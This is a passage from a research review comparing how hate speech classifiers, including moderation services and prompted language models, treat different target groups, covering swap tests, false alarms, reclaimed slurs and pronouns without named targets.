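| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | −0.2 (−1.0 to 0.7) | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | −0.2 (−0.4 to 0.0) | 0.9% |

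Three of the four models missed significantly more hate against women. Immigrants were the only other group with a clear excess of missed hate, and only in Hy4. Balanced accuracy did not indicate the size of a model's gap in missed hate. DeepSeek had the highest balanced accuracy but the second-largest gap, while MiniMax had the lowest balanced accuracy and the smallest gap.

Hy4's errors were concentrated on two groups and a small set of templates. Among the templates where its classification depended on the group, it missed 30 sentences about women and 15 about immigrants. The published gaps imply only three or four misses for the other five groups combined. At least 11 of the 15 misses for immigrants were on templates that Hy4 also missed for women, so these sentences were probably close to its threshold for hate speech regardless of the group named.

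Some of the missed sentences about women were overtly hateful. Eight expressed strong dislike, such as "I really can't stand women like you", four contained profanity, and three described women in very negative terms, such as "Women are just so sickening". Another nine contained misspellings or similar changes. Some of these are variants of other templates, so they add less evidence than nine independent sentences would.

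### The reasons the models gave

Wang and Song also compared the explanations each model generated when it failed to flag a sentence about women with those it generated when it flagged the same sentence about other groups. For example, Hy4's explanation described "I really can't stand women like you" as a "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender", but described the version about trans people as an attack on the group.

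They used text patterns to check whether each reason contained a reference to a protected group or characteristic, or a claim that the sentence did not target a protected group or was only personal. They counted a contrast when the reason for the miss contained such a claim and the reason for at least one correct verdict on the same template contained such a reference. They found a contrast in 22 of Hy4's 30 missed templates, 9 of DeepSeek's 16 and 4 of GLM's 6. MiniMax missed only two, with no contrast in either.

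The contrast shows that these models explain their verdicts differently for women than for other groups. It is weaker evidence of why the verdicts differ, because a model that has labelled a sentence harmless will usually explain that it does not attack a group, whichever group the sentence names. When Hy4 missed sentences about immigrants, its explanations showed a contrast in 9 of 15 templates, not far below the share for women, though it often described the hostility to immigrants as political opinion. A better comparison would match missed sentences about women with missed sentences about other groups, but the models missed too few of the latter.

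The text patterns may also exaggerate the contrast. They count "toward a woman" as a sign that the model treated the hostility as personal, but the published description lists no similar pattern for phrases such as "toward a Muslim". Wang and Song do not report how many contrasts depended on "toward a woman".

Some of the models' classifications are also reasonable, since "women like you" can refer to particular people. But "Women are just so sickening" can't be read that way, so ambiguity doesn't explain every hateful sentence the models missed.

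### Adding a definition of hate speech

A model might miss hate against women because the prompt doesn't list sex as a protected characteristic. To test this, Wang and Song reran the 2,947 sentences with HateCheck's definition of hate speech in the prompt. The definition covers abuse that targets people for belonging to a protected group and lists sex and gender identity among the protected characteristics.

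The gap for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4, from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek and from 1.6 to 1.5 for GLM. The changes for Hy4 and DeepSeek were not statistically significant, and Wang and Song conclude that the definition left the gap unchanged. That conclusion is too strong for DeepSeek, whose missed templates for women fell from 16 to 9. The interval for the change in its gap runs from a reduction of 4.1 points, which would nearly close the gap, to an increase of 0.5, so the test is too small to tell whether the definition helped.

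Even Hy4's small improvement is partly due to how the gap is calculated. The model missed 30 sentences about women without the definition and 27 with it, a fall of about 0.9 points. Most of the remaining drop in the gap came from Hy4 missing more hate against immigrants, which raised the average that Wang and Song compared with the result for women.

Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, a statistically significant change. It now missed 13 sentences that it had caught before, with the explanation that "immigrants are not listed among the protected groups in the provided definition". This is correct, because the definition mentions only national or ethnic origin, while HateCheck treats immigrants as a protected group. Hy4 was following its instructions, so the error lies at least partly in the definition. A definition added to a prompt should therefore name every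 group the classifier is supposed to cover.

### False alarms

Without controlling for wording, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. But 8 of these 13 false alarms were on sentences containing slurs that Black speakers had reclaimed, and HateCheck includes sentences with reclaimed slurs for only some groups. On the templates that exist for all seven groups, the excess in the false alarm rate for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

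Most other gaps in false alarms also shrank toward zero when Wang and Song held the wording fixed. Flagging reclaimed slurs is still a problem for the people who use them, but it does not show that the classifier responds to the group's name. The test can also miss real differences because it has only 96 harmless templates, so an excess of 3.6 points is just three or four templates.

The same problem may affect Jin and colleagues' precision figures. GPT-HateCheck also includes reclaimed slurs, so part of Llama Guard 3's lower precision for Black people could come from those texts.

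Other errors had little to do with the target group. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it, and these errors were spread evenly across the groups.

The result for prompted classifiers does not hold for every moderation service. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five commercial services in 2024, including OpenAI's and Perspective. Swapping group names generally changed the scores of harmless sentences more than those of hateful ones, as one would expect if hateful sentences already scored close to the maximum.

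*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that Perspective flagged 595 machine-generated texts about gay people, of which only 87 were hateful. One harmless text that detectors flagged began "Gay people are awesome". The test did not put other groups into the same sentences, but a sentence like that contains little besides the mention of gay people that could explain the error.

### Which differences recur

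The most consistent result in the swap tests is that classifiers detect hate against women less often than hate against other groups. Röttger and colleagues found this in 2020 in two BERT encoders they had fine-tuned on different datasets. One classified 34.9% of the sentences about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for every other group. The other classified 52.3% of the sentences about women correctly. Jin and colleagues found lower scores for women in all five of their models, and Wang and Song found more missed hate against women in three of four models.

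The pattern is less clear when the texts differ between groups. Hartmann and colleagues report that women were among the groups for which commercial services were most accurate. On ToxiGen's machine-generated statements, four of the five services had their best result for women, while OpenAI's had its worst. They used a version of AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, so a service can rank texts about women well and still give many of the hateful ones a score below 0.5.

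By contrast, *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that eight prompted language models were on average worst at detecting hate against women, with a detection score of 0.57. Scores were almost as low for Black people (0.58) and Muslims (0.59), and highest for LGBTQ+ people (0.69). These texts also differed in more than the group they named, so the ranking reflects how people write about each group as well as how the models respond to its name.

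Results for disabled people vary more between systems. Röttger and colleagues' two encoders correctly classified 37.1% and 71.0% of sentences about this group. The encoders had the same architecture, so the difference must come from training, most likely the data. Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial services often missed hate against disabled people, but none of Wang and Song's models had a clear excess of misses for this group.

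The encoder that did badly on disabled people was fine-tuned on a collection of tweets by Founta and colleagues, which was also the original data for ToxDect-roberta. Its three weakest groups, disabled people, women and immigrants, are among the four groups for which ToxDect-roberta has low recall. This overlap is another sign that the data matter. Jin and colleagues suspect that the collection contains too little hate against these groups, but the collection does not record whom each tweet targets.

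More training examples would not necessarily solve the problem. *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors* (2021) examines a BERT classifier that performed much better on hate against South Asians and Arabs than on hate against women and immigrants, although its training data contained far more examples about women and immigrants. The paper suggests that differences in how people express hate against each group also affect performance.

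All of Jin and colleagues' models gave higher scores for gay people, Black people and Muslims, but Wang and Song's test could hardly have detected this difference. Wang and Song's models caught nearly all the hate against these three groups and against trans people, so a higher score would rarely have changed how a sentence was classified.

Comparing overall accuracy can hide the same pattern. Röttger and colleagues found that Perspective was right on about 80% of sentences for every group. If a classifier catches more hate against Muslims than against women but also flags more harmless sentences about Muslims, its accuracy can be the same for both groups. Perspective may also have changed between that test and the later one.

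### What this suggests for embedding-based classifiers

The direct evidence matches these results for some groups. Cheremetiev and colleagues' NV-Embed classifier gave "are stupid" higher scores when the target was Muslims or Black people than when it was gay people or white people. In the Google study of PaLM 2, the classifier with a trained head flagged harmless comments about Muslims more than twice as often as those about Christians, but it flagged harmless comments about Black people slightly less often than those about the majority group. The evidence therefore best supports the prediction that an embedding-based classifier will give higher scores for Muslims, while the results for Black people and gay people are mixed.

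Cheremetiev and colleagues did not test women or disabled people, the two groups with lower scores in all of Jin and colleagues' models. The PaLM 2 study included comments about women, and the trained head's false positive rate on them was close to its rate for the majority group. This gives no sign of unusually low scores for women, but the rate covers only false positives on real comments and does not measure missed hate.

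It is still reasonable to expect lower recall for women from embedding-based classifiers, since fine-tuned encoders, a moderation service and several LLM-based systems all show it. The cause may be different, though. A prompted classifier can treat hostility toward women as a personal matter because of how it interprets the question. The head of an embedding-based classifier isn't given a question, so the difference in recall would have to come from its training labels or from how the embedding represents the sentence.

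For immigrants, the training data could even reverse the direction of the bias. Cheremetiev and colleagues found that their NV-Embed classifier tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration in the Implicit Hate Corpus as hate, and confidently recognized hateful calls for deportation. The corpus draws partly on anti-immigrant accounts. A head trained on such data may learn to treat immigration as a sign of hate, whereas Hy4 tended to treat hostility toward immigrants as political opinion.

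The 94% accuracy of Yang's classifier does not rule out any of these gaps, since all four of Wang and Song's models did at least as well on HateCheck by balanced accuracy. Running the same 421 templates through an embedding-based classifier would take little computation and measure its gaps directly.

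## Wider comparisons: race, religion, sexuality, nationality and majority groups

Unlike HateCheck, several larger tests include majority groups such as white people and Christians. These tests mostly evaluate moderation services and prompted LLMs, so they provide only indirect evidence about embedding-based classifiers.

### 125 groups in the same sentences

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) put 125 group names into the same hostile sentences. Each sentence paired "all" or "some" with a group and a hostile phrase, as in "All [GROUP] are violent" or "Some [GROUP] are ruining our country". Most also had one of 70 endings, which ranged from vague calls to act to calls for extermination. The full set had over 1.3 million sentences, of which 958,500 were hostile and about 379,000 were positive or neutral.

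The paper gives the number of hostile phrases as 55, but its other figures fit 54. Two opening words, 54 phrases and 71 endings (counting no ending as one) make 7,668 sentences per group, the number the paper reports, or 958,500 for 125 groups. The error doesn't affect the comparison, because every group appears in the same sentences. A more important limit is that nearly all the sentences end in a call to action, so the test includes few of the borderline sentences on which gaps tend to be largest.

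Fasching and Lelkes scored the sentences with three moderation services, from OpenAI, Mistral and Google (Perspective), and four prompted LLMs: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. They asked each LLM to rate the text from 1 to 10 and decide whether to flag it, but did not define hate speech in the prompt. The table shows average scores across all seven systems for six of the paper's twelve categories of group. The last column gives the number of names that the paper masks as slurs.

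| Category | Average score | Names | Slurs among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 0.822 | 8 | 5 |
| Race | 0.786 | 20 | About 14 |
| Gender | 0.769 | 9 | 6 |
| Religion | 0.737 | 13 | 1 |
| Migration | 0.686 | 6 | 1 |
| Class | 0.576 | 10 | At most 1 |

The three categories with the highest averages are also the only three in which most names are slurs. Slurs raise hate scores regardless of the rest of the sentence, so the ranking does not show that hostility toward gay people scores higher than the same hostility toward Muslims. If the five slurs for sexual orientation averaged 0.90 and the three neutral names averaged 0.69, the category would average 0.82, as in the table, even though its neutral names scored below the average for religion.

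The categories also mix minorities with majorities. The race category includes "whites" and several slurs for white people, and seven of the 13 religious names refer to Christians or Christian denominations. A high average for race could therefore hide a large gap between terms for Black people and terms for white people.

### Christians and "woke people"

Scores from different systems are not directly comparable. Mistral's moderation service averaged 0.943 on the hostile sentences, while Perspective averaged 0.514. Fasching and Lelkes estimate that Mistral's service flags a text when its score exceeds 0.629 and OpenAI's does so at about 0.40, so a text scoring 0.5 would be flagged as hateful by OpenAI's service but not by Mistral's. For Perspective, they used the general toxicity score, which measures something broader than hate speech.

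The paper gives Christians and "woke people" as examples of groups on which the systems disagree. The systems' scores span a range of 0.382 for Christians and 0.526 for "woke people". The table shows the six systems for which the paper states both averages.

| System | Christians | "Woke people" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.027 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.397 |
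| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.104 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| Perspective | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.080 |

Much of this disagreement comes from Mistral's service, which gives almost every hostile sentence a high score. Its overall average exceeds Perspective's by 0.429, which is more than the spread for Christians. Among the other five systems in the table, the spread is nearly the same for both groups, at 0.226 for Christians and 0.229 for "woke people". The larger spread for "woke people" across all six systems is therefore weak evidence that scores generally vary more for that group.

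Comparing the two groups within one system is more informative, because both scores are on the same scale. All six systems scored hostility toward Christians higher. The gap was by far the largest in OpenAI's service, as expected from rules that protect religion but not political views.

The prompted LLMs could make different decisions about different groups even if the scores were equal. Mistral Large began flagging sentences about Christians and "woke people" at a score of about 0.4, but sentences about Asians only at about 0.5. Fasching and Lelkes found similar differences in the other three LLMs. The two moderation services whose decisions were known used one threshold for every group, so any unequal treatment there comes from the scores.

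### Harmless sentences and slurs

Positive sentences such as "All [GROUP] are great people" test for false alarms. When the group's name was not a slur, most systems gave these sentences an average score below 0.02, but Mistral's moderation service and Perspective averaged about 0.1. Mistral's service averaged above 0.1 for blind people, white-collar workers and Republicans, so its false alarms were not confined to frequently attacked minorities.

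The same service scored praise for white nationalists and Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it at 0.03 or less. Fasching and Lelkes count the high scores as false positives, but a moderator could reasonably treat praise for the Klan as support for hatred.

Scores for positive sentences differed most for "alt-right members", with averages of 0.957 from Mistral's service and 0.000 from GPT-4o. Scores also varied widely for positive sentences containing racial slurs. For slurs against Black people, Claude's averages ranged from 0.855 to 0.998 and those of OpenAI's service from 0.018 to 0.142. Averaged over all the systems, the most severe of these slurs scored 0.616, compared with 0.526 for an antisemitic slur and 0.519 for a homophobic one. The gap between two names for the same group can therefore depend partly on whether a system gives more weight to the word or to the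 tone of the sentence. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs, so its averages for them cover only some of the sentences.

### Minority and majority words in commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues compared minorities with majorities by pairing each of 34 words for minority groups with a majority word, such as "muslim" with "christian" and "gay" with "straight". Swapping these words in Dixon and colleagues' templates gave 25,738 pairs of short sentences, half of them toxic. Swapping them in posts from HateXplain, a collection of annotated social media posts, gave another 9,190 pairs, 85% of them toxic. They ran both sets through the moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and through Perspective.

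Most minority words scored higher than their majority counterparts. The gap was largest for LGBTQ+ people, for whom it appeared in every service and both sets of sentences. It was small for women and Black people. Words for Latino people usually scored lower than words for white people, and words for Asian people showed little sign of scoring higher.

The paper illustrates the method with one harmless sentence, "Being [GROUP] is fun". The scores are averages over the five services.

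| Minority version | Score | Majority version | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 0.42 | Christian | 0.36 | +0.06 |
| LGBTQIA+ | 0.31 | Straight | 0.25 | +0.06 |
| Jewish | 0.40 | Christian | 0.36 | +0.04 |
| Black | 0.31 | White | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| Female | 0.16 | Male | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Latinx | 0.24 | White | 0.33 | −0.09 |
| Asian | 0.21 | White | 0.33 | −0.12 |

One sentence cannot establish a pattern, but the high score for "white" fits Kohankhaki and colleagues' suspicion that templates raise scores for white people. The low scores for Asian and Latino people also match the Google study of PaLM 2, where the embedding-based classifier raised relatively few false alarms for these groups.

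Scores depended as much on the word used for a group as on the group itself. "Gay" scored 0.24 higher than its majority counterpart on average, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" scored only 0.05 higher. Some pairs also differed in more than the target group. The word list pairs "latino" with "white man", which adds a word, and "arabic" with "christian", which replaces a language or ethnicity with a religion.

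The swaps in real posts are harder to interpret. In one post, the swap turned a complaint about Muslim immigration to a town into a complaint about Christian immigration, which readers would understand differently. The sample is also uneven, with 4,140 pairs for Muslims, 97% of them toxic, but only 31 for disabled people. The short templates are therefore better evidence of how a group's name affects the score.

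Services differed in which groups they scored higher. Amazon's service had the largest gaps, for Muslims and Jews, but these gaps disappeared in toxic sentences. OpenAI's had the smallest gaps overall.

Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jews, although half of the texts were harmless, and it also did badly on texts about Muslims. But the swap test showed no large gap between Muslims and Christians. These results could both arise because Google's service also scores topics, including "Religion & belief". Hartmann and colleagues used the highest score among the categories that best matched each dataset's labels. If those categories included "Religion & belief", any mention of a religious group could raise a text's score, which would cause many false alarms but little difference between Muslims and Christians.

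Two of the researchers read a sample of 928 false positives to find out why the services made errors. They attributed 27% of Microsoft's false positives and 15% of OpenAI's to a group name in an otherwise neutral sentence, compared with 6% of Perspective's. These percentages depend on judgment, since the two readers agreed only moderately when they coded texts independently.

*Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) reports that five moderation services wrongly flagged text related to nine identity groups more often than other text. The services were more likely to flag non-Christian content as violent or hateful, and tended to flag content about disability for self-harm or health reasons. The texts were a mix of user posts and longer texts related to generative AI, and they differed in more than the group they mentioned.

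### Rozado's 2023 test of OpenAI's service

An older test covers more majority groups. Rozado (2023) tested OpenAI's moderation service as it was in January 2023 and reported the results in *Danger in the Machine*, a brief for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank. Rozado combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 templates to make 6,764 sentences for each group, then averaged each group's hate scores. The table shows where some of the 78 group names ranked, with 1 for the highest average.

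| Minority or less powerful group | Rank | Majority or more powerful group | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Disabled people" | 1 | "Non-disabled" | 23 |
| "Blacks" | 2 | "Whites" | 25 |
| "African Americans" | 19 | "Whites" | 25 |
| "Gay people" | 3 | "Straight people" | 27 |
| "Homosexuals" | 12 | "Heterosexuals" | 30 |
| "Transgender people" | 7 | "Cisgender people" | 31 |
| "Muslims" | 10 | "Christians" | 37 |
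| "Women" | 21 | "Men" | 51 |

The minority name ranked higher in every pair, but ranks do not show the size of a gap, and they depended considerably on which name was used for a group. "Blacks" and "African Americans" were 17 places apart, while "African Americans" and "Whites" were only six apart. Disabled people ranked highest, but Jin and colleagues later found low scores for this group in five other models.

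Rozado reports that whether a sentence was about women or men accounted for about 8% of the variation in scores. The rest came from the adjective, the template and their combinations with the group. The gap between women and men could still be large, because the sentences differed greatly in how hostile they were.

Rozado argues that the order largely follows left-leaning views about which groups are vulnerable, with exceptions such as the low ranks of old people, poor people and people with little education. A simpler explanation for these exceptions is that OpenAI's definition of hate does not cover age, income or education. It also leaves out political affiliation, which explains why political groups ranked low but not why liberals ranked above conservatives. The definition covers race and religion in general, so it cannot explain the gaps between Black and white people or between Muslims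 and Christians.

### Later versions of OpenAI's service

The 2023 results are now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has replaced the model. Hartmann and colleagues tested OpenAI's service between March and August 2024, before the upgrade to a model based on GPT-4o. They found that it had the smallest gaps of five services, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether it had improved on its own earlier version.

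Fasching and Lelkes tested the GPT-4o-based model, which gave hostile sentences about Christians an average score of 0.814. That is about twice the model's estimated threshold, so it does not generally miss hostility toward this majority group. The average alone is not enough to tell whether hostile sentences about Muslims score higher.

Neither test used Rozado's sentences, so the scores cannot show how much the gaps have changed. Running the original 6,764 sentences per group through the current service would show this.

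### Differences in dehumanizing language

Templates leave out much of the variety in how people express hate. Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Hate Speech*, used more varied posts from DynaHate to test whether prompted LLMs could recognize dehumanization, which they define as denying that people are fully human, for example by comparing them to insects. DynaHate's annotators wrote many of its examples to fool a classifier, so the posts are not a natural sample of online speech.

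The researchers combined 906 dehumanizing posts with 906 posts that contained other kinds of hate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most accurate, at 78.4%, while GPT-4.1 mini was close to chance. Mistral 7B most often misclassified other hate as dehumanization when the targets were gay men, Chinese people or trans people. It more often missed dehumanization of refugees and South Asians. Claude more often missed dehumanization when the targets were lesbians or immigrants.

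These differences may come partly from the way the paper calculates error rates. It divides both the missed cases and the false alarms for a group by all the posts about that group, so the rates depend on how many of those posts are dehumanizing. Comparing the group counts in the paper's two test sets suggests that roughly 70% of the posts about refugees were dehumanizing, against about 40% of those about trans people. A model that missed the same share of dehumanizing posts and wrongly flagged the same share of other posts for both groups would therefore appear to miss more dehumanization of refugees and raise more false alarms about trans people.

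The task also differs from ordinary hate speech detection. A model that misclassifies an insult to gay men as dehumanization has still detected hostility toward them. The results are evidence that models classify hostility differently for different groups, but they do not show which groups' harmless posts a moderation system would remove.

### National groups

There is much less evidence about nationalities than about race, religion or sexuality. OpenAI's definition of hate covers nationality, but none of Fasching and Lelkes' 125 group names refers to a nationality. Among these studies, only Rozado's ranks individual nationalities.

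| National group | Rank among Rozado's 78 names |
|---|---|
| Mexicans | 20 |
| Indians | 22 |
| Germans | 32 |
| Chinese | 34 |
| Japanese | 36 |
| Italians | 43 |
| Russians | 44 |
| Canadians | 45 |
| Britons | 48 |
| Americans | 50 |

Nine of the ten nationalities fall between women, at 21, and men, at 51, and Mexicans are just above men. Rozado used one name for each nationality, and some are ambiguous. "Indians", for example, can also mean Native Americans. The order applies to one service in January 2023 and is not a sound basis for predicting a current classifier's scores.

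There is weaker evidence that some nationalities raise scores. Hartmann and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to a service's errors by masking it and measuring the change in score. "Chinese" was among the five strongest contributors to OpenAI's false positives on ToxiGen, and "Israeli" also contributed to false positives in their tests. But they did not try other nationalities in the same sentences, so these words may stand out partly because of the text around them.

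*Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a broader task on texts from twelve datasets. Systems had to detect hateful or stereotypical content and identify which of nine characteristics it targeted. Both prompted LLMs and fine-tuned models were consistently less accurate for nationality and physical appearance than for most other characteristics.

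Fine-tuning reduced the differences between characteristics but did not remove them. With Llama 3.1 8B and no examples in the prompt, the highest and lowest miss rates across characteristics differed by about 60 percentage points, compared with about 20 points for the best fine-tuned encoders. Some of the fine-tuned systems were GPT-2 models with a classification layer on the last token. This design is close to an embedding-based classifier, except that training also changed the language model.

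The systems may have detected hostility based on nationality despite their low accuracy for that category. Majumdar and colleagues labelled attacks on Chinese people as bias based on nationality but attacks on Asians as bias based on race. A system that detected an attack on Chinese people but labelled it as racial would therefore have the wrong characteristic, although a classifier with a single hate score could still have flagged the text correctly.

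## Pronouns and unnamed targets

Many hostile comments don't name the group they target, unlike the sentences in swap tests. Someone replying to a post about Muslims can write "they" and rely on the thread to make the target clear. Most classifiers score each comment without its thread, as *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) points out, so they can't use that context to identify the target.

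### Five forms of one sentence

The table keeps the words "I can't stand" and changes how the writer refers to the target.

| Form | Example | What the comment reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named group | "I can't stand Muslims" | The group, and that the hostility covers all of it | Very little |
| "These [GROUP]" | "I can't stand these Muslims" | The group | Whether the writer means a few people or everyone in the group |
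| "[GROUP] like you" | "I can't stand Muslims like you" | The group, and that the writer counts the reader as a member | Whether the hostility is toward one person, some members or the whole group |
| "Those people" | "I can't stand those people" | That the targets are people | Which people, and whether they belong to a protected group |
| Bare pronoun | "I can't stand them" or "I can't stand you" | Almost nothing | Who the target is, and whether "them" refers to people at all |

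HateCheck labels the first three forms hateful, but some prompted classifiers treat "women like you" as a personal matter. Röttger and colleagues also recorded whether each hateful case targets a group in general or individuals, so a tester can compare results for the two without writing new sentences.

The last two forms contain no group name, but their embeddings can still reflect the pronoun. The GDELT Project's undated demonstration, *The Severe Gender & Racial Bias In Embedding Search*, compared "he" and "she" versions of six short passages about a chief executive. With a frozen embedding model, the "he" version was closer to the search term "ceo" in all six pairs, by 0.010 to 0.023. A classifier head could therefore learn a weight for "they" or "you", as it can for a group name, depending on how annotators labelled comments that contain those words.

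### Two opposite errors

Hate speech needs a target, but the writer doesn't have to name it, as *Multi-Task Learning with Sentiment, Emotion, and Target Detection to Recognize Hate Speech* (2021) notes. A classifier that sees one comment at a time can therefore miss hate whose target is clear only from the thread. It can also flag general abuse that has nothing to do with a protected group.

Reducing false positives tends to increase false negatives, and vice versa. Suppose that 100 comments read "Send them home", of which 30 refer to immigrants and 70 to a losing football team. A classifier that sees only the comment, without the thread, gives all 100 the same score. If it flags them, it produces 70 false positives, and if it doesn't, it misses 30 hateful comments. The most accurate probability it could give is 0.3, which is below the usual threshold of 0.5. More training data or a better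 language model would not help, because the text does not identify the target.

Text from some sources identifies the target more often than text from others. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues fine-tuned an encoder on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus to predict which kinds of group a comment targets (*Targeted Identity Group Prediction in Hate Speech Corpora*, 2022). On HateCheck, which usually names the group, its F1 scores were between 0.93 and 0.97. On 7,801 hateful posts from the social media platform Gab, they were 0.77 for religion, 0.62 for race, 0.40 for national origin and 0.24 for disability.

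Unnamed targets are only one possible reason for the drop. Gab posts also differ in style from the training data, and some groups are rare in both datasets. Human annotators agreed only moderately on the targets in the training data.

### Pronouns that refer back to a named group

HateCheck has two tests in which a pronoun and the group name appear in the same text. One puts the pronoun in a later clause, as in "I have met many [GROUP] and I hate every single one of them." The other spreads the reference over two sentences, as in "Of course they are stupid. They are just [GROUP] after all." Three more tests contain abuse that HateCheck labels non-hateful because it targets an object, an individual or an unprotected group.

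The table shows the percentage of cases that each system classified correctly in December 2020 and January 2021. The first two systems are BERT encoders fine-tuned on tweets, the first on a collection by Davidson and colleagues and the second on one by Founta and colleagues. Perspective and SiftNinja are commercial moderation services.

| Test | Correct label | Cases | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
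|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun in a later clause | Hateful | 140 | 87.1 | 80.7 | 99.3 | 0.7 |
| Pronoun in a separate sentence | Hateful | 133 | 85.7 | 70.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Abuse of objects | Not hateful | 65 | 87.7 | 84.6 | 95.4 | 100.0 |
| Abuse of individuals | Not hateful | 65 | 27.7 | 55.4 | 84.6 | 100.0 |
| Abuse of unprotected groups | Not hateful | 62 | 35.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 98.4 |

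SiftNinja did well on the non-hateful cases only because it flagged very little. It caught just 9% of all the hateful cases in HateCheck.

On direct statements such as "I hate [GROUP]", Perspective scored 98.6% and the Davidson encoder scored 88.6%, and both did about as well on the pronoun tests. The Founta encoder dropped from 90.7% on direct statements to 70.7% when the pronoun was in a separate sentence.

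A classifier could score well on these tests without working out what the pronoun refers to. Each case contains both a group name and hostile words, so even a classifier that ignored word order could catch it. HateCheck has no matching harmless cases where the pronoun refers to something else, such as "I live with two Muslims. We have cockroaches and I hate every single one of them." A classifier that flagged this example as often as the hateful version would be responding to the words without linking "them" to the cockroaches.

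### Abuse that names no protected group

The BERT encoders wrongly flagged much of the abuse of individuals, such as "You make me sick", but rarely flagged complaints about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". The training labels should have discouraged the errors on abuse, because Röttger and colleagues merged tweets that were only offensive or abusive into the non-hateful class. But they also gave extra weight to the hateful tweets, which made up only 5% to 6% of each collection, and this probably made both encoders more likely to flag borderline text.

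Newer prompted classifiers make the same kind of error. Wang and Song found 26 HateCheck cases that all four of their models got wrong, when about 2.7 would be expected if the models made their errors independently within each type of test. Twenty-four of the 26 were abuse of individuals or unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage" and "She should be killed", which HateCheck labels non-hateful but the models flagged.

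Such strong agreement suggests that the models all apply a broader definition of hate speech than HateCheck does. Some researchers also use a broader definition. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) instructs an LLM to label hostility toward "any person, group, or institution" as hate when the context makes the target clear. "You are human garbage" could be hateful by that standard, though OpenAI's rules would treat it as harassment. But the models do not flag all such abuse. HateCheck has 192 cases of abuse aimed at objects, individuals and unprotected groups, so the 24 shared errors make up at most one in eight.

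Adding HateCheck's definition to the prompt might have corrected many of the 24 errors, but Wang and Song tried the definition only on templates that name one of the seven protected groups.

A broader definition does not explain every verdict. All four models, including GLM, flagged "She should be killed", but GLM did not flag "I really am just going to murder that woman", which it described as frustration with an individual. HateCheck's labels are the reverse, with the first sentence non-hateful and the second hateful. A definition that included all threats would cover both sentences, and one that required hostility to women as a group could exclude both, so GLM's two answers fit none of these standards.

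### Hiding the subject of the sentence

Another way to study unnamed targets is to remove the name. Negretti and Raimundo (2024), in *Evaluating Hate Speech Detection to Unseen Target Groups*, used a grammar parser to find the subject and object of each sentence in ToxiGen, masked one of them and reran ToxiGen's own classifier, a fine-tuned encoder. They also masked 20,000 tweets from a collection about the war in Ukraine they had gathered to study hate against Slavic people. A different classifier had labelled half of these tweets hateful and half non-hateful. The table shows their published counts for masked subjects.

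| Texts about | Total | Changed to hateful | Changed to non-hateful | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latino people | 18,545 | 5,259 (28.4%) | 860 (4.6%) | 12,426 (67.0%) |
| People with mental disorders | 18,659 | 6,429 (34.5%) | 145 (0.8%) | 12,085 (64.8%) |
| The war in Ukraine | 20,000 | 1,201 (6.0%) | 254 (1.3%) | 18,545 (92.7%) |

Masking the group names mostly changed labels from non-hateful to hateful, the opposite of what we would expect if the names mainly raised the score. About half of ToxiGen's texts are harmless. If the classifier originally labelled half of the texts non-hateful, masking would have changed about 57% of those labels for Latino people and 69% for people with mental disorders.

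This doesn't show that naming these groups makes a text less likely to be flagged. The parser selected words by grammatical role, so the masked subject may not have been the group name. The mask itself may also have raised the score, because a masked sentence is unlike ordinary text. Masking a random word in each sentence would have tested for this, but Negretti and Raimundo report no such control.

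Among the 13 ToxiGen groups, decisions changed least for Middle Eastern people, though the paper gives no figure for them. Negretti and Raimundo attribute the even smaller change for the tweets to the classifier's unfamiliarity with Slavic people as a target. But the tweets were also written by real users, not a language model, and a search for words such as "war" and "putin" returns many posts that aren't about Slavic people. The comparison therefore can't separate unfamiliarity with the group from differences in the text.

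### "Us and them"

An older approach used pronouns as evidence of "othering", language that divides people into "us" and "them" (Alorainy, Burnap and colleagues, 2018, *The Enemy Among Us*). The paper's example "send them home" contains no insult, so a classifier that depends on hateful words would miss it.

The study's four sets of tweets contained about 530 hateful tweets and 6,960 others. Pairs of pronouns such as "we" and "them" appeared in 17.6% of the hateful tweets but only 0.9% of the rest, so roughly 60% of the tweets with such a pair were hateful, compared with 7% of all the tweets. The pairs were therefore a strong clue that a tweet was hateful, but more than four-fifths of the hateful tweets had none.

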